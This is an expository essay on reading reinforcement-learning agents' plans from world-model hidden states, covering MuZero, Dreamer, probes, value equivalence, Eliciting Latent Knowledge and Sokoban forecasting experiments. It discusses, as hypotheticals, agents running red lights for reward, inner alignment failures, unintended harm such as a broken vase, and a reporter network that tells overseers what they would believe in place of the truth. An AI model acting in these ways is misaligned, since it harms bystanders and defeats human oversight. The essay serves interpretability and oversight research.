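# Reading an Agent's Plans from the Hidden States of Its World Model

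## World models, plans and what it means to read one

A world model is a learned network, or part of one, that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Some artificial agents choose what to do by running such a model forward on several candidate actions and comparing the predicted results. The model holds its predictions as arrays of numbers called hidden states, or latent states, and engineers can record all of them. If people could work out what the numbers represent, they might learn what an agent is about to do.

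*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose controller runs a red light because that shortens the journey. A warning a few seconds ahead would let someone intervene. The car's past behaviour might not provide that warning, and an agent's own account of its intentions, if it can give one, may be wrong. A readout, meaning a statement about an agent's plan that comes from its internal states, would be a separate source of evidence. How much a readout could contain depends a good deal on how the agent uses its world model, which varies widely between agents.

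### Agents, rewards and models

Most of the relevant research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as one frame of a video game, and responds with an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, and it usually gives a probability for each available action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, normally with a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

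The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy, so value depends on who is acting. The online essay *EfficientZero* illustrates this with chess: a position eight points of material down still has a high value if Magnus Carlsen is playing it against an amateur. To choose actions using these values, an agent must also know which state each action leads to, which a world model can predict. Agents that use a world model are called model-based, and agents that learn a policy or values directly from experience are called model-free.

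In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) observes that some researchers use "world model" only for an explicit model of how the environment changes, which can be run forward step by step, while others use it for any network whose internal representations capture predictive regularities. Oh also distinguishes a trajectory, which is a sequence of steps in the real environment, from a rollout, which is a sequence of imagined steps produced by running a world model forward.

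A plan is an internal representation of future actions or outcomes that influences which action the agent takes now. This definition excludes forecasts that have no effect on the agent's choice, and habits that reliably lead to good outcomes without representing them.

### How MuZero searches

The clearest case of an agent with a plan to read is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks:

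- representation, s = h(o), which turns the observations so far into a hidden state s;
- dynamics, (r, s′) = g(s, a), which takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state s′;
- prediction, (p, v) = f(s), which gives, for any hidden state, a probability p for each action and an estimate v of the value.

Applying h once and then g repeatedly produces a rollout. The number of possible action sequences quickly becomes too large to try them all, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined states and mostly explores the promising branches. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the highest-scoring action at every state until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. There g computes the new hidden state and f evaluates it. The search then averages that value into the estimate for every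 action along the path.

The score balances what the search has found so far against what the network suggested at the outset. In slightly simplified form it is

score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found after action a, P(a) is the probability that f gave to a, N(a) is the number of visits to a, and N is the number of visits to all actions from that state. (The full rule adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25, which is negligible in a small search.)

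This example uses invented numbers for a puzzle that ends after two moves, each either left or right. There are no rewards along the way and no discount, and the value is the estimated chance of solving the puzzle. At the start, f gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. After either first move, f gives right the higher probability. Every score is zero before any visits, and these ties go to the action with the higher probability.

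| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Imagined path | Value at its end | Updated average for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.5 | left 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | left, right | 0.1 | left 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | right | 0.4 | right 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | right, right | 0.9 | right 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | right, right, and past the end | 0.9 | right 0.73 |

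The fifth simulation runs past the end of the puzzle because MuZero does not treat final states specially. Its training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there. After five simulations, the search has visited left twice and right three times. MuZero turns these counts into probabilities, 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and draws its move from them. The network's initial preference was the other way round. Looking two moves ahead changed it, since after one move left still had the higher value, 0.5 compared with 0.4 for right.

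A real search is much larger (Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games), but its record has the same form. Someone who wants to read MuZero's plan can therefore read part of it directly from the tree, which contains the sequence "right, right" with its visit counts and values. But the tree doesn't describe the position that the sequence is supposed to lead to. That position exists only as a hidden state, which in the Atari version is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each point, or 9,216 in all.

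The training does not require those numbers to mean anything to a person. It takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model forward for five steps along the actions the agent took, and adjusts all three networks together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the observed ones, the predicted values closer to the returns that followed, and the predicted action probabilities closer to those the search produced. The training objective does not require the hidden state to reproduce the observation or match the true state of the game, as long as it supports correct values (a property researchers call value equivalence). The search excludes illegal moves only at the current position. Further down the tree, it does not check imagined moves against the rules and relies on the network having learned not to propose illegal ones.

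MuZero's search tree also gives an observer limited information about the agent's plans because MuZero runs a new search at every time step. The tree shows which sequence of moves the agent currently favours, but Chung and colleagues point out that the agent may depart from the most-visited rollout because the next search can produce a different result.

The other is that some of the foresight may lie outside the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search available to fully trained agents. In Go, the agent kept getting stronger as its time per move increased from 0.1 to 10 seconds. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent already played well with a single simulation, using only the probabilities from f. They suggest that the policy network has absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. If so, an Atari-playing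 MuZero may often act well for reasons that barely appear in its search record.

### How Dreamer differs

Dreamer also learns a world model and imagines the future, but it does so while improving its policy rather than while choosing actions. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes three activities that alternate or run in parallel. The agent fits its world model to past experience, improves its policy on rollouts inside that model, and acts in the real environment to collect more experience. To act, it computes the current hidden state from the history of the episode and passes that state to the policy network, without comparing imagined futures.

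An earlier agent, PlaNet, used a similar world model but, like MuZero, searched over action sequences before each action. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with PlaNet on 20 simulated control tasks, and after five million environment steps Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet 332. An agent that searches only during training can evidently do very well, and a method that can read plans only from agents that search as they act would miss it.

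The third version of the algorithm, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present, has a hidden state in two parts:

- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), a running memory that the network updates from its previous hidden state and previous action;
- z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t), a compact code for the current observation x_t, given that memory.

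Another network, the dynamics predictor, estimates z_t from h_t alone, so the model can imagine future steps without new observations. During training, the model and the policy network (the "actor") generate imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, and another network (the "critic") estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. When acting in the actual environment, the agent samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". With this design, Dreamer became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, a task that takes a long chain of preparatory steps.

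Dreamer's training suggests what its hidden state contains when the agent acts. The world model learns to reconstruct the observation, to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to predict its own next code. These tasks call for a good estimate of the present situation and of how a given action would change it. None of them requires the hidden state to store the actions the agent will take. In the 2019 version, the world model also stays fixed while the policy learns, so policy learning does not directly shape the hidden state. The hidden state may therefore hold an estimate of the situation but no action sequence. The actor's own layers, which are part of the policy network rather than the world model, could in principle contain something more like a plan.

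An observer could still alternate between running the actor and the world model to produce an imagined rollout. This might forecast Dreamer's behaviour quite accurately, but it would not be reading Dreamer's plan, because Dreamer does not produce or use that rollout when it acts.

Researchers are still developing the approach. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the fourth version of Dreamer, which combines a 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model with a 400-million-parameter network that compresses the video frames. The agent learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, again by training its policy on imagined rollouts.

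### Explicit, implicit and non-planning agents

Chung and colleagues define planning as interacting with a simulator or world model to help choose later actions, and they sort agents into three types.

Explicit planning agents do this by design. MuZero, for example, plans with a hand-written search procedure, while Thinker gives the agent extra actions for querying a world model and lets it learn how to use them. Thinker's imagined steps are as visible as MuZero's, but it is generally unclear in advance which of its few rollouts the agent will follow.

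Implicit planning agents behave as if they plan, though they have no separate world model or search procedure. The usual example is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and performs better when given more computing steps before it moves. If DRC has a plan, it must be in the hidden states of its policy network.

Non-planning agents neither have planning machinery nor behave as if they plan. Chung and colleagues put most model-free agents in this group and use IMPALA as their example. The hidden states of such an agent may be just a compact description of its situation.

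The boundary between implicit planning and non-planning is the least secure part of this scheme because it depends on how agents behave, and a network that has learned enough good heuristics might be mistaken for a planner. Dreamer is also hard to classify. It has a world model, but after training it chooses actions without using the model's predictions of the future, so it does not count as an explicit planning agent when it acts. Oh uses "implicit" in a different sense, to describe a world model that exposes no separate dynamics function, whether or not the agent plans.

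### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's hidden states. They record the hidden state in many situations, label each one with the quantity (such as a box's position or the agent's third action from now), fit the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. Many probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the answer from raw information that the network never used. For the same reason, a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of an identical probe given only the observation.

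A decoder is meant to turn the whole hidden state back into something a person can look at, such as an image, an action sequence or a piece of text, whereas a probe is typically used to answer one question about it. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth network to MuZero, a decoder d that maps a hidden state s to a reconstructed observation, d(s) = ô. Training penalises the difference between ô and the real observation, both for the current state and for states that the dynamics network has predicted several steps ahead. Because the decoder is trained together with the rest of MuZero, it can also change the hidden states it is meant to display. Dreamer's world model already includes a decoder.

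Individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to address this problem. It rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the entries. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to a single feature, meaning a direction or unit in the hidden state that tracks one recognisable property. People still have to label the entries, usually by looking at the inputs that make each one large, and the analysis misses any information lost in the reconstruction.

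Researchers use probes, decoders and sparse autoencoders to observe a network without disturbing it. Activation patching is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to a hidden state. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as two boards that differ in the position of one box, copies the internal values at one place from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the decision depends on information at that place. The method does not show how the network encodes that information, and a patch can create a combination of values that would never arise in normal use.

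The most ambitious programme aims to understand the computation itself. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) argued that neural networks contain meaningful features, that people can study circuits of these features as small algorithms, and that similar features and circuits recur across different networks. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers trace those weights by hand or with software, which is slow work. The early examples came from networks that classify images, which have no actions to plan.

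### Four claims about a readout

A researcher studying an agent trained on box-pushing puzzles might say she can read its plan. She could be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

A researcher who decodes a hidden state may have shown only that it represents the state of the world, such as where the boxes are. That is worth knowing, but almost any competent agent must represent its surroundings somehow, even if it does not plan. The result is more interesting when the decoded state is an imagined one, several steps ahead in MuZero's search tree. Even then, it shows only what the model predicts would follow from certain actions, which the agent may have considered and rejected.

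A more relevant claim is that the hidden state reveals what the agent will do. This is difficult to establish because future actions are often predictable from the situation alone. If the agent is in a corridor with one exit, a probe that recovers the corridor can predict the next five moves even if the agent has no plan. So the probe has to beat a baseline that predicts actions from the situation. Failing to beat it doesn't rule out a plan, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong quantity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DRC plans in terms of squares on the board, but probes for its actions one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline.

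A further claim is that the decoded content causes the behaviour. A network can carry information that nothing downstream uses, and a probe will still find it. To support the causal claim, the researcher has to intervene. She might edit the hidden state so that the decoded plan sends the box to a different target, and then see whether the agent pushes it there. Without this step, she has a forecast decoded from the agent's hidden state, but she has not yet shown that it is a plan as defined above.

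Finally, she may claim to understand the algorithm that produces the plan, including how the network generates candidate routes, compares them and chooses one. This matters most when the agent meets something new. A probe's accuracy on ten thousand familiar puzzles gives little assurance that it will be right on an unfamiliar one, but understanding the mechanism might let her predict where the readout will fail.

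In real agents, these claims do not each depend on the one before. MuZero's search algorithm is known exactly, because people wrote it, and the visit counts provably determine the move, but the contents of its imagined states are obscure. With an implicit planning agent such as DRC, a researcher might decode a plan and show by intervention that it steers the agent, while having very little idea how the network arrived at it.

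## Theoretical arguments for and against readable plans

A general argument for expecting plans to be readable is that an agent must somehow represent the consequences it uses to choose its actions. If it predicts them with a world model, the representations are in that model. A person who understood the model could therefore look at its predictions and see which futures the agent is considering.

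The argument for readable plans can fail in several places. An agent may act as though it foresees consequences without holding them in any hidden state. Its world model may leave out the consequences that people care about. Even if the model represents them, people may have no reliable way to translate the representation. Theorists have studied these problems through theorems about idealised agents and thought experiments about systems far more capable than MuZero.

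### Ruthenis's case for the world model

In the essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that tools for understanding and editing the world model of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human or greater ability across most tasks) would be enough to align it, meaning to make it pursue what people want, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People could find the concept they care about in the world model and train the system to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new policy on top of it or write a search procedure over it by hand.

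Two ideas support the claim that people could achieve this. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the useful ways of summarising the world are largely a feature of the world itself. If so, different learners should arrive at similar concepts, and people should recognise many of an AI's concepts. The second is that a world model has to supply information to many other parts of an agent, such as its planner and its learned habits, and each part must be able to find any concept it needs. Ruthenis infers that the model will store its concepts in a consistent format that stays stable over time. Researchers who worked out that format could then interpret the whole model at once, whereas they would have to interpret the agent's habits one at a time.

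Ruthenis is more cautious about plans. They too would need a stable format, because a planner has to be able to use the plans it made earlier. But Ruthenis sees fewer reasons to expect this, thinks the format could be much harder to decode, and doubts that it would be similar in people and AIs, or even in two different AIs. Ruthenis considers the possibility that plans use the same format as the world model, so that learning to read one would mean learning to read the other, but calls this "unduly optimistic". The general argument for readable plans depends on a very similar assumption.

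The essay also divides a world model into a store of concepts and a simulation engine, which runs imagined scenarios using those concepts. Most of the arguments for readability apply to the store, but someone who wants to read plans is more interested in the engine. Ruthenis claims only that people would get some insight into the engine by seeing which concepts are active in a simulation and how strongly. Those activations could be quite ambiguous. A careful driver and a malicious one may both imagine a collision, so an observer who sees that the concept "collision" is active still needs to know whether the agent is steering towards it or away from it.

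The essay itself cites evidence from language models against a consistent format. Researchers used ROME, a technique for editing single facts in such a model, to change the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model would then discuss the tower as if it stood in Rome, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have done so. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet found the unified model, and that some systems are not capable enough to need one. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep separate models of the two activities if they never overlap. Once it argues with its opponent during a game, a heated exchange may affect the next move, so it has to combine what it knows. This is a sensible reason to expect more unity in more general systems. But both explanations Ruthenis favours protect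 the hypothesis from unfavourable evidence, so the case for a single readable format remained mostly a prediction.

Readers of the essay raised a different difficulty. One pointed out that even a strong natural abstraction hypothesis covers a concept only if it has a natural abstraction, the AI learns it faithfully, and people can understand it. Trees and dogs probably meet these conditions. Another argued that a model can describe the same situation in many ways, and that training determines which of them it leaves out. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of description it had a use for, but did not accept that this would rule out most of the concepts people need.

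### Does a search tree make an agent transparent?

Plans seem easier to read in an agent with a built-in search procedure, because it records the futures it considers. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, prompted an early discussion of this point. According to the essay *EfficientZero*, the agent reached 116% of median human performance across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. In December 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted *misc questions about efficientzero*, a list of questions with his own answers, which he expected to be partly wrong.

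One question was whether a scaled-up EfficientZero could have an inner alignment failure, in which training for one objective produces an agent that pursues another. Here, the part of the network that predicts reward might instead learn to predict something that usually accompanies reward. Kokotajlo wrote that he normally thought about such failures in black-box networks and that EfficientZero was "a bit more transparent (because of the tree search at the heart)", but he thought the usual arguments would still apply.

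An agent's search tree can show which action the agent will choose, but it reveals little about what the values in the tree measure. Suppose a delivery robot's search gives a route across a lawn a value of 0.9 and a route along the pavement 0.7. Anyone can predict from these values that the robot will cross the lawn. But the network that produced them may have learned to predict completed deliveries, or the sound of a doorbell, which accompanied every completed delivery in training. The trees would look the same until the robot came across a doorbell with no customer. The hidden states in the tree also need decoding, as they did when Guei and colleagues studied MuZero.

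Another participant in the discussion guessed that EfficientZero had only one to ten million parameters and described it as a tiny network attached to an enormous amount of search. They thought that searching huge trees would scale badly as the modelled world became more complex. If so, more capable successors would have to do more of their computation inside the network, as a trained MuZero already seems to do in Atari. "A bit more transparent" therefore seems a fair description of EfficientZero but might be too generous for the larger systems under discussion.

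### What general competence implies

If an agent has no search tree or separate world model, the first question is whether it has a world model at all. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions it must have one.

The environment in their proof has a finite number of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence could be eventually reaching the kitchen and turning on the dishwasher in the next step. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's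 chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. At the greater depth, the bound is still only 0.022 for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). An agent that is competent over long sequences must therefore have a good deal of information about the environment, even if it often fails.

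In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent is a robot that can try a door that opens with probability 0.3, and she wants to recover that number from its choices. She asks the robot to try the door ten times and lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. When r is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so a robot that chooses well bets on more than two. When r is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it switches. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. With more trials, she could estimate the probability more precisely. A good but imperfect robot may switch slightly early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

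Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this algorithm on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at goals of greater depth n. Richens and colleagues also prove that no comparable result holds for an agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, so its choices do not reveal how likely that action is to succeed.

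*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about p. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot can bet either that the door opens on its first try or that it stays shut several times in a row. If p = 0.3, the robot prefers a bet on three failures (probability 0.34) to a bet on one success, but prefers one success to four failures (probability 0.24). These two choices place p between about 0.28 and 0.32.

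These results sometimes encourage people who look for world models inside networks, and Richens and colleagues present them partly in that way. They argue that the agent's policy is a function of its activations, so the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. But an agent can encode a world model in this sense without ever representing a future. An agent could, for example, look up its actions in an enormous table with an entry for every goal and every relevant history. If the entries are good enough, the agent satisfies the theorem, and the door experiment recovers the probability of 0.3. Yet 0.3 appears nowhere in the table, and the experimenter obtains it by comparing the agent's answers to many different bets. During any one task, the hidden state may contain only what is needed for that task.

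A real network is too small to be such a table, so it presumably compresses the information. A reusable world model would be an efficient way to do that, which gives researchers a reason to look for one. The theorem doesn't specify where in the network the model would be or what format it would have, and Richens and colleagues state that it does not establish that the agent uses the model for planning.

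The algorithm takes the agent's goal and policy as inputs and infers how the environment behaves, but a person worried about an agent's plans usually knows a fair amount about the environment and wants to discover the goal. The algorithm also estimates how the environment really behaves, whereas a plan depends on how the agent believes it behaves. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to them, which is a considerable assumption about an agent one does not yet understand.

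The best reply is that a supervisor may not need to find the model inside the agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an extracted model would be most accurate for the agents that are best at long-term goals, which are also the agents people most need to supervise. A supervisor could, without access to the weights, use the extracted model to check a plan she already had by simulating where it would lead. Extraction is currently impractical outside toy problems. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with its own probability, and Richens and colleagues list more scalable algorithms as future work.

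### What a world model can leave out

The theorem applies to agents that are competent at a very wide range of goals. Many agents have only a single reward, and their world models may leave out a great deal. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains how much a model can omit without hurting the agent's performance.

Planning with values rests on an operation called the Bellman update. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update for state s is

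T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

where the agent draws action A from its policy, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and S′ is the next state. In words, the update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up. Repeating it many times, starting from any v, leads to the true value of each state under that policy. A world model supplies its own r and its own probabilities for S′, and so produces its own updates.

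Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they produce the same update for every policy in Π and every function in V. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent that will only use those policies and functions doesn't need to distinguish between the models and can use whichever is simpler.

For example, a cleaning robot in a doorway has to cross a room to reach its charger, and its reward function wrongly ignores damage. Crossing earns no reward and breaks a vase with probability 0.8. Docking then earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, whether or not the vase is broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update at the doorway is 0.9 × (0.8·v(broken) + 0.2·v(intact)). This table compares the true model with a false one in which the vase never breaks.

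| What v measures | v(broken) | v(intact) | Update, true model | Update, false model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward still to come | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whether the vase survives | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The robot's reward depends only on the first row, where the models agree. More generally, they agree for every function that gives the two outcomes the same value. So a third model with only one hidden state for "across the room" would work equally well for the robot.

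If the robot has learned that model, no probe can determine from the hidden state whether the robot expects the vase to break. A probe computes its answer from the hidden state alone, so it must give the same answer for any two situations that share a hidden state. The most accurate probe would always answer "broken", which would be right 80% of the time and require no access to the robot. More training data or a more powerful probe would not help, because the hidden state does not contain the information.

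MuZero's training objective, described earlier, allows this kind of merging. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain MuZero's success. They prove that when capacity is limited, the model that best predicts the next state may give wrong values even though another model of the same size would give correct ones. *EfficientZero* gives the example of a self-driving car that would spend most of its capacity on clouds and waving branches if it predicted every pixel of its video feed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also treats the ability to disregard irrelevant aspects of the environment as an advantage. However, what counts as irrelevant depends on the reward, and the robot's reward makes the vase irrelevant too.

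The most important reply is that an agent with many different goals would have much less room to merge things. Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring a model to give correct updates for more policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For example, in a world with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a model of the transitions has 360 free numbers. If the model has to give correct updates for four suitably independent policies and five independent functions, at most 200 remain free, and with ten independent functions none do.

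But additional goals can't fully determine the model if they all ignore some detail, such as the condition of the vase. Suppose the 10 states include one pair that differ only in that detail. Functions that ignore the vase give both states the same value, and so does any weighted sum of such functions. At most nine of them can be independent, however many the designers add, so Grimm and colleagues' bound can't fall below 40. This leaves one free number for each of the 40 combinations of state and action, because the model can divide the probability between "broken" and "intact" in any way. Adding a single task in which the vase matters could fix this.

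This also explains why value equivalence is compatible with the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues assume competence at goals defined over every state of the environment. These would include "reach the charger with the vase intact", which requires the agent to distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. Cifuentes's version of the theorem also holds for agents that cannot observe everything, provided their goals refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A robot whose goals all concern the view from a camera that never faces the vase could be extremely capable without representing any damage to it.

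Another reply is that merging is optional. A trained network may keep plenty of information it does not need, because nothing removes it, and designers can add training losses that preserve more of the environment. How much of this information survives in practice is an empirical question.

Another reply distinguishes plans from side effects. If the robot needed something inside the vase, breaking it would affect the reward, and the model could not merge the two outcomes without making the robot worse at its task. The same is true of any harm an agent causes as a means to its goal. The value-equivalence objection therefore applies mainly to harm the agent does not intend. A perfect readout of the cleaning robot's plan would show that it intends to cross the room and dock, but would give the vase's owner no warning. Anyone who reads plans to prevent accidents therefore needs to work out their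 consequences separately.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the model does represent the broken vase, someone still has to find the representation. The obvious method is to train another network to answer questions about it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a way this could go wrong even if the new network performs perfectly in every test.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people use these predictions to decide how to operate the vault. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the predicted video looks fine. The AI may well represent the theft, since it has to understand what is happening in the room to predict the video, but people cannot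 see the theft in the video.

The designers therefore train a "reporter", a network that receives the AI's hidden state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This could produce a reporter that finds the AI's representation of the diamond and translates it into a yes or no. It could also produce one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both reporters answer yes when the diamond is plainly there and no when a thief carries it out in full view. They differ only when the picture is in front of the camera, where people either have no label to give or give the wrong one. Correct labels therefore don't make the first reporter more likely than the second, and wrong labels make the second more likely.

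The same problem can affect a readout of plans. Suppose people watch decoded rollouts from the cleaning robot and label each one by whether the robot is about to break something. A reporter trained on those labels may learn to recognise rollouts that look destructive to a person. It would then miss a vase breaking out of sight, even though the robot's world model predicts the break.

One reply is that the honest reporter should be easier to learn, because reading an answer already in the hidden state should take less machinery than simulating a human observer. Researchers could therefore favour small or fast reporters, and the habit of using simple probes has a similar motive. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe situations in which such proposals would fail. The AI might use concepts so unlike human ones that translating "the diamond is in the vault" takes a long computation. If it also has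 to predict people's behaviour, it may already contain a model of what they believe, which a reporter could read with very little computation. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they treated a coherent story of failure as enough to reject a proposal. This kind of failure is far-fetched for an agent trained on a puzzle game with no people in its environment, where a small probe has little chance of simulating a human observer. It is more credible for systems trained on large amounts of human writing.

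Ruthenis claims that a fully readable world model would solve the problem. Researchers who had worked out the model's format could look up the diamond directly, so there would be no human labels for a reporter to imitate. This avoids the problem only if the model has a consistent format and people can decode it without relying on the same fallible judgements.

Interventions can catch some probes that detect the wrong thing. If a probe for the vase had picked up something irrelevant, editing what it found would probably not change the robot's route. But a probe that had found the robot's model of human beliefs might still pass this test, because a robot that takes people's beliefs into account when planning would also respond to that edit.

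Better labels are the most practical remedy. In a game or a simulator, the software records whether the vase actually broke, so a reporter that imitates human mistakes will lose accuracy where a person would be wrong. Such records are often unavailable outside simulators, particularly for events that someone has deliberately hidden. But an agent's future actions are much easier to label than their hidden effects, because a researcher can record the hidden state, wait a few steps and see whether the robot turned left. Chung and colleagues use this method to test what an agent's inner state adds to a forecast of its behaviour.

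## Forecasting tests that give a predictor the agent's inner state

If an agent's internal computation contains its plan, a forecaster given access to that computation should predict the agent's behavior better than one without it. Chung and colleagues tested this on four agents that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Good play therefore requires thinking several moves ahead, which makes Sokoban a sensible place to look for plans.

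### Two forecasts and four inner states

The predictor is a separate neural network that receives the current board and the action the agent has just chosen, then predicts the agent's next five actions in order. A prediction counts as correct only if all five actions are right. In another version, the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will step on a blue tile within the next five steps. The tile has no effect on the reward, so it stands in for something that people might care about but the agent has no reason to track. Chung and colleagues scored these event forecasts using F1, which is high only if the predictor catches most of the real events and raises few false alarms.

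The forecasting tests compared a baseline predictor, which receives only the board and the action, with one that also receives part of the agent's inner state, meaning the computations that led to the current action. These computations differ a lot between the four agents.

| Agent | Type | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planning | The most-visited rollout in its search |
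| Thinker | Explicit planning | All its rollouts, with a summary of its search tree |
| DRC | Implicit planning | The hidden states of its recurrent network at every internal computing step |
| IMPALA | Non-planning | The output of the last block of its convolutional network |

Each agent learned from 25 million transitions, or steps of play. The trained agents then produced 50,000 transitions for training the predictors and another 10,000 for testing them. Chung and colleagues also tried smaller training sets, down to 1,000 transitions. They had the agents always take their most probable action, which removed chance from their choices. In the main tests, they trained three agents of each type and three predictors for each agent.

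These predictors, which combined a convolutional network with a three-layer Transformer, were much more powerful than a typical probe. But the baseline predictor was just as powerful, so the comparison still shows how much the inner state helps prediction.

### What the inner state added

With 50,000 training transitions, the predictor got all five actions right 40% of the time without MuZero's plan and 87% of the time with it. The gain for Thinker was similar. Even 40% is far better than guessing, since there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves in four directions. If errors at different steps were independent, these rates would correspond to getting each action right about 83% and 97% of the time.

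MuZero's most-visited rollout includes a list of actions, so the predictor didn't have to interpret the hidden states much. It mainly had to copy the list and learn when the agent was likely to depart from it. The 87% probably measures how closely MuZero follows that rollout. Thinker's result is a little more surprising, because the predictor had to work out which of several rollouts the agent would follow.

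The inner state improved the action forecasts only moderately for DRC and IMPALA, and Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain "minimal" in their slides on the study. They suggest that the hidden states may contain plans, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The agent has learned to pick out boxes and walls over 25 million transitions, whereas the predictor has to learn this from 50,000 at most. A better description of the board would improve the forecasts even if the agent had no plan, and the gain for IMPALA suggests that this accounts for at least some of the effect.

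*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that DRC's plan is a map with a direction for each square. A predictor would have to trace a route through this map to get the next five actions, which may be why the hidden state helped so little even though it contains a plan.

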